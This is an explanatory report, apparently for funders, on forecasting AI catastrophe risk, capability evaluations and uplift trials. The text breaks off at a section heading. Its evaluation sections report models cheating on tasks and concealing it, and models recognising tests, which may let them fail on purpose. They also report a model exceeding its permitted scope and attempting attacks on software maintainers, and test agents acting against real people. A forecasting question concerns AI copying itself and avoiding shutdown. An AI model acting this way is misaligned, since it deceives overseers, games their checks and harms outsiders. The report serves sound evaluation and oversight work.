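D is the improvement in accuracy that a forecaster can expect from replacing the old estimate q with the new estimate p, if p is right. The accuracy score here is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The maximum possible value belongs to a question that reveals for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. It equals the entropy of the present estimate, a standard measure of uncertainty:

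maximum = −r × log(r) − (1 − r) × log(1 − r)

percentage of maximum = 100 × value of information / maximum

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who sees a 25% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. This person thinks a crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. With base-10 logarithms, which Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, uses in her published code for the measure, the calculation is:

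- If the event happens: D(0.062, 0.25) ≈ 0.0536
- If it doesn't: D(0.297, 0.25) ≈ 0.0025
- Value of information: 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127
- Maximum: −0.25 × log(0.25) − 0.75 × log(0.75) ≈ 0.2442
- Percentage of maximum: 0.0127 / 0.2442 ≈ 5.2%

The question is therefore worth about 5% as much to this person as knowing the outcome for certain would be. Using a different base for the logarithm would change both values in the same proportion, so the percentage would stay the same.

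Evidence that shifts a belief only slightly can matter more to a decision than evidence that shifts it a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give a second example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the crux event at 20%. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. By the formula, this crux is worth about 0.0023, less than a fifth as much as the first. But suppose both people are officials deciding on a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 2%. The first official would take it whatever happened, because even their lower estimate, 6.2%, is well over the threshold, so the answer has no decision value. The second wouldn't take it today but would if the crux event happened, so the answer could change their decision.

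One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues argued similarly that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high. For anyone who agrees, closing the gap between the two numbers is less urgent than it looks.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the institute's 2022 tournament. In the adversarial collaboration that Karger mentioned, run in April and May 2023, they asked both sides to work out what evidence would settle their dispute. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, and its wider network recommended most of the other 11 participants, who were concerned about AI.

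The participants read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best ideas into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on.

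The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

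In a survey at the end, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as that group did itself, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly.

### Which cruxes moved each side

The table shows median answers to some of the most informative questions. Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to add up as they did in the worked example.

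| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
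| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster sees at least a 5% risk | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters see at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| An AI system swings an election without human direction | 2% | 20% | 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

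The concerned group cared most about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A theoretical solution would cut their median estimate to 2%, but would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous, or to see technology that could kill everyone. Each group would also learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change mainly as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. If so, a funder can learn from these questions whose judgement each group trusts, but not what research to pay for.

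The median person in both groups would learn nothing about existential risk from some popular topics, such as whether American economic growth averages at least 4% a year to 2030 or whether the United States requires tests of AI systems before release. Such evidence could still help rank risks. Economic growth, for example, could reveal a lot about jobs and inequality, which the question didn't cover. To find evidence that would change the order of several risks, researchers would have to ask how the same event would change people's estimates of each one.

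The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. What they call a question's "value of discrimination" is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer. They measured disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate, if the other were right. They calculated the value for all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

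The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by the end of 2030. Counting both its short and long versions, it was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The researchers illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

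| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if there is none by the deadline | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine Blake's and Yael's forecasts of a positive finding into one probability, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Weighting the two outcomes by this probability gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, but they seem to have applied the 5.35% reduction on their logarithmic scale to the gap in points. On either calculation, the best question they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

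Even this small gain depends on whose forecast is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is correct, it shrinks to 20.9. The two would come closer mainly because Yael would worry less if the tests found nothing. A positive finding would push them further apart, since Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight points and Blake's would barely move.

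Some evidence would probably widen the gap. One concerned participant started at 30% and expected to fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, or rise to about 34% if they didn't. A sceptic paired with this person started at almost zero, would not have moved either way, and saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would change their minds. If the two forecasts are combined in the same way, the expected gap grows from 30 to about 33 points.

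### Why evidence from this decade closes so little of the gap

Part of the reason is that someone's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% could still change their mind completely, but they can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

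The two groups also disagree about when the danger would come. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. The median probability was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 22nd century or later has little reason to change their mind because of what AI can do in 2030.

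A disagreement about how to reason underlies this. Many sceptics argued that a long chain of things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while many concerned participants argued that a long chain of things would have to go right for it to survive. If each chain has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the sceptic concludes that the chance of extinction is about 3%, and the concerned person concludes that the chance of survival is about 3%. Evidence about a single step would not show which chain describes the world.

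One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that the concerned side may rely on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future have a poor record, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not strong enough to overcome it. This reply is a good reason to doubt estimates as high as 25%, but a weaker reason to accept 0.1%, since superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within two years.

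Two people can also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that resists a government's attempts to turn it off, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically meets the question's wording. They might give very different answers in advance even if they would react the same way to the same event.

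Rosenberg and colleagues measured the effect of each question separately and didn't ask about combinations. People might change their minds much more if several surprising things happened together. It would be wrong to add up the percentages for the separate questions, because the events are related. For example, if AI can copy itself, it is also more likely to be able to write better AI.

### Can interviews produce better questions?

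The small effects might also mean that nobody has found the right questions yet. McCaslin and colleagues tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, then to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The person then chose one event, imagined that it had happened, and named a later event that would change the estimate again. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that links near-term events to a distant outcome and shows how the probability changes along each branch.

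The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters rated all of them, at about a minute each, and then spent around 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold. For questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 2.5% of the time if there were no real difference). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

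| Question | Origin | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Do developers have to disable an AI system that seeks power by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Are pathogens that could cause extinction feasible by 2030? | Interviews | 1.37% |
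| Does OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence? | Forecasting website | 0.28% |
| Does a computer pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029? | Forecasting website | 0.27% |

The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of them had already passed a screening for informativeness, partly by the same eight raters, while the team chose the website questions for their popularity. Users of those websites pick questions that interest them, and have no reason to prefer ones that shed light on extinction. The result therefore supports the whole process of interviewing, writing and screening, but doesn't show how much the interviews contributed. Two interview questions that the team picked at random from the lower-rated half offer a rough check. They came 13th and 20th out of 23, so not every interview question beat the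 popular ones.

The averages also depend on only eight raters. The question about voting and money scored high partly because of one enthusiastic rater, and for every question at least one rater thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average by arguing that one unusual opinion among eight may represent a real faction in a larger population, but it may also be a mistake, and eight raters are too few to tell. All eight had been sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, with an average risk estimate of about 0.25%, so "nine times as informative" describes what would change the minds of similar sceptics.

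A group of 11 concerned experts also rated some of these questions, though only four to six of them answered each one. They too gave the question about voting and money the highest score among those due by 2030. This agreement is more useful to a funder than the exact ratio, because it identifies an event that both groups would take seriously and that monitoring could detect. However, if the event happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise about thirteenfold, while the experts' would nearly double.

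The method takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews or help from language models. Molly reports that in a 2023 contest, participants rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than questions written by people. She cautions that the contest was tiny, but it suggests that producing questions need not be the main obstacle; getting careful ratings from enough people is harder.

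### How much weight the answers can bear

With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. After allowing for chance, Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of their questions were not reliably better than others, although the results for the concerned group's top questions were fairly robust. A ranking of 37 questions by so few people can help researchers choose what to study next, but it shouldn't determine how a large budget is spent.

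The answers also changed when people thought for longer. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant expected such events to raise their estimate of existential risk to 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour, the median fell to 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers this time ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have thought early disasters would prompt governments to act, and others that such disasters would show it was already too late.

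People may not react to events as they predict. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to pay attention. As the questions resolve, researchers can check this by asking the same people for new estimates and comparing them with what those people predicted.

Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration run until 2030. Many could resolve "yes" at any time but can resolve "no" only at the deadline. The best shared crux would therefore have most of its effect late, since it narrows the disagreement mainly if evaluators find nothing. Anyone who uses the list before then should check whether recent events already meet a question's wording, and how much an answer would matter. If AI solved one of the famous open maths problems on the list, it would make headlines,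 but the sceptics' median estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's would be slightly lower than without it. If developers tried to disable an expensive AI system because it had sought power, for example by hacking or by taking control of a bank account, the concerned group's median would be 30% instead of 18%, and the sceptics' 0.20% instead of 0.12%.

Deciding whether an event counts can be difficult. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what it means for an AI system to avoid being shut down. The system might only have to rent servers from several companies, so that a new copy starts when someone turns one off, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. A "yes" is more likely but less alarming under the easier definition, and two people who gave the same forecast may have been answering different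 questions. A funder who plans to act on such a result should agree on the definition with the evaluators before the test, and write down which programme would gain or lose money under each outcome.

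## Can capability tests show which dangers are close?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, either before or after its release. It depends less on opinion than a survey does, and it can produce results in days. But each test covers only some of the steps by which an AI system could cause harm. Anyone who uses the results to set priorities has to know which steps the test covered, how well it measured them, and what else would have to go wrong for the harm to occur.

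### From a danger to a score

Evaluators begin with a risk pathway and pick a stage that AI might make easier. In one pathway for cyberattacks, an attacker gets into a company's network, takes control of one machine after another, and then steals data or shuts the company down. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on the middle stage. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a test in which a model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it.

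The evaluators then build tasks with a clear right answer, so that a computer can score them. In the simplest cyber tasks, they hide a piece of text in a system with security flaws, and a model passes if it retrieves the text. A cyber range, such as The Last Ones, is closer to a real attack because the model has to combine many skills over a long time.

A model's pass on a test means little unless we know how hard the task is for people. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours.

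Next, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, let it use many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and may switch off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A model may therefore fail only because the evaluators stopped too early.

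Finally, the evaluators score the attempts and compare the result with a threshold. Fixing the threshold beforehand makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. People can still argue about how many systems count as "many". In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

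### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some tests instead measure a model's tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody has asked it to do harm. Misuse depends mostly on capability, since the criminal supplies the intention. People would lose control of an AI system only if it had both the ability to cause serious harm and a tendency to act against their wishes.

In a capability test, evaluators push the model as hard as they can. In a tendency test, they need ordinary conditions, because a model that misbehaves only under heavy pressure may never do so in normal use. METR (2026), which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, believes that even a detail like the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

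A model's maker may also describe its tendencies too favourably. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting the limits of a task. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests found the model went beyond its permitted scope and, in some tests, attempted attacks on people who maintain widely used software. Gooding was writing for a security company, which has a commercial interest in such findings.

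Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave well in a tendency test but badly elsewhere, or fail a capability test on purpose. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. Success is better evidence of ability because it is much harder to fake, unless the model cheats.

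METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, which included cheating and concealing misbehaviour, were fairly obvious. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But a well-behaved successor would be hard to interpret, because it might have better tendencies or training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says nobody can tell which from a normal pre-release test, because this takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

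### What ten runs can settle

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, which makes it look as if the success rate doubled in a month.

Ten runs of each version are too few to show that. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88% (95% intervals). If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

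| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
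| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

For some decisions the exact success rate hardly matters. An attacker with a 30% chance of succeeding on each try has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵), provided that failed attempts don't alert anyone. A government deciding whether to warn companies could have acted on the first success, but it needed more runs or other evidence to know how fast the danger was growing. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, which is better evidence of a jump than the change from three successes to six.

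The December results are much clearer. AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

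The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months on the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Because that prediction was wrong, the result should move estimates more than an expected success would. Reassuring results can also go out of date quickly. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that such networks were safe would have been wrong within about three months.

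But the twelve successes were all on one network. The intervals in the table describe how often a model would succeed if AISI ran the same range again, not what share of real companies it could break into. To estimate that share, AISI would need to test models on many different networks, even if it made only a few attempts on each.

A mistake in the test network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, although they still had no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from starting points outside and inside the network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The set-up mistake may explain part of the difference in results, but the two evaluators also used different targets and may have given the model different amounts of time and help.

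### One model, three time horizons

METR summarises a model's abilities in a single number, the time horizon. Its researchers give a model many software tasks, measure how long each takes a skilled person, and find the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In its simplest form, the curve they fit is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 3 hours or less. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably do 12 hours of work. The hours also measure the person's time, and the model may take much more or less.

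METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
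| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for software engineering that the model didn't do, although finding a way around a test may itself be a useful skill for a hacker. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

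METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A funder who quoted "11 hours" as an independent finding would give the number more weight than METR did.

The trend across models is more certain than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend might still be biased if stronger programmers did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

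Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends a straight line on METR's chart to predict when a danger will arrive should check that the steps along it are comparable in difficulty.

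METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. So the models may be able to speed up the programming in AI research well before they can choose what to research.

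### When models outgrow a test

Evaluators can find the limit of a model's ability only if some tasks are too hard for it. AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and by May 2026 Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

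METR had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. So an apparent acceleration may be partly due to chance.

Evaluators can replace old tasks with new ones, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. In either case, the 100% score shows that the old test can no longer distinguish between strong models,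 but it doesn't show that the model can exploit every flaw.

A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests. AISI built the Cooling Tower range to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed only because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the result did not show how well it could attack industrial equipment. Evaluators have to read what the model did, as well as count its passes, to catch mistakes like this.

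### From a passed test to a real attack

Automatic scoring makes tests quick and objective, but it also makes them unlike most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and rarely had penalties for mistakes. A real attacker's whole operation can fail because one mistake sets off an alarm. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. AISI also turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation.

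Taking over a network is also only one step in an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, then a 40% chance of getting into the network, a 30% chance of taking it over and a 20% chance of avoiding the security team. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2%. If a new model raises the chance of taking over the network to 100%, the overall chance rises to 4%, which is more than three times as high but still far below the 100% recorded in the test.

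Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the December result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own. Many of those networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

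Safeguards offer only temporary protection, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are not far behind. AISI found that recent open models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Haigh expects this to happen during 2027. Capability tests can therefore give defenders a rough deadline for preparing for cyberattacks, which most surveys cannot.

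The test results on automating AI research are less consistent with evidence from outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest, and that the length of the tasks it handled at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had predicted. This is a good reason to discount forecasts that treat benchmark hours as hours of real work, but a weaker reason to discount the cyber results, because breaking into a network has a clear goal, much like a test.

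### The risks that have few tests

OpenAI rates its models for danger in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). In biology, researchers have also given models a virology test and run a laboratory trial with novices. These subjects suit testing because one model can attempt a dangerous task alone or help one person with it.

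Two of the 272 experts' five most common worries, power centralisation and loss of consensus reality, are much harder to test. Whether a small group gains control of a country depends on laws, armies, courts and who owns the AI, so testing a model alone can't measure that risk. AISI's large experiments on how AI persuades people can show whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but not whether a whole society would stop agreeing on basic facts.

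A funder may therefore overestimate the risks that have tests relative to those that don't. Suppose the funder first estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks and from power centralisation at 10 units each. A striking test result then raises the cyberattack estimate to 15. Power centralisation has no comparable test, so its estimate stays at 10 and it now ranks second, although good evidence might have raised it to 20 or lowered it to 5. The funder should still take the cyber result into account, but should give power centralisation a wide range and not lower its estimate because there are no alarming test results.

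Some test results should also change estimates for risks that have no test of their own. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems become able to do more of their work, refusals will matter less. Longer time horizons are therefore weak evidence about power centralisation as well as about AI research. Evaluators could strengthen the evidence by testing models on the kinds of administrative work such a person would need, though the results still wouldn't show whether courts or voters would stop the attempt.

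### Who runs the tests?

AI companies do much of the testing themselves, and they see their models first. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement. High ratings like these are more believable because a company has little reason to invent a danger that requires burdensome precautions, although it may gain from seeming to have the most powerful model. A company's claim that its model falls below a threshold should be checked more carefully.

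Government institutes such as AISI don't sell the models they test. In July 2026 AISI worked with CAISI, its American counterpart, on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so the institutes could test it without special access from its developer.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in response. It resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It ran the Zero Energy test without internet access. This is safer, but a real attacker could look things up online, so the test may understate what a model could do.

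Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see models that the public can't. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match the promise, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

METR's first long investigation at Anthropic shows what inside access can add. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Its researchers found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as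 fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the case for a lasting acceleration would have been much weaker without the unreleased models.

The investigation still didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it looks as if it has. METR's best guess was that overall progress was about 2 times as fast, but it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 was possible. It attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, so on its best guess AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. Anthropic could have avoided some of this uncertainty by stating in advance which measure it would use and how sure it had to be.

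Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic removed much of the most important evidence from the public report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Similarly, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol if they relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

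Laws that require independent audits could give evaluators a right of access, but Mother Jones reports that such requirements are developing slowly in American states and in Congress. According to the Associated Press, the agreement that six technology companies signed with the White House in September provides for an external auditor but is voluntary, so METR's access still depends on each company's permission. An audit law would be most useful if it covered unreleased models, let auditors publish their conclusions without the company's approval, and gave a regulator the evidence that the company keeps from the public.

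## What do controlled trials with people show about the harm AI adds?

A model can do well on a test and still be little help to the person using it. That person may ask the wrong question, believe a wrong answer, or lack the practical skill to follow a right one. Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI helps people, comparing those who have access to it with similar people who don't.

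### How an uplift trial works

Researchers choose one step of a risk pathway, such as growing the cells in which a virus multiplies, and find a harmless task that needs the same skills. They recruit the kind of people they are worried about and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

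Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. If the most able students all chose AI, their ability would look like uplift. When chance decides who gets AI, the groups should differ only in AI access and by chance, and a statistical test can show how large a difference chance alone would often produce.

Researchers also need to say in advance what counts as success. Suppose AI makes no difference and a trial tests ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that picked its main outcome afterwards could present that false alarm as its finding.

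*Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* describes an early experiment by RAND, an American think-tank. Several dozen researchers, in small teams, spent seven weeks planning a biological attack on paper, some with AI and some with only the internet. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. The best plan came from a team of AI specialists. Its score would have looked like evidence that the model had helped if not for the team's chat logs, which showed that they had taken the plan from academic papers and not from the model.

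### From a virology test to a risk estimate

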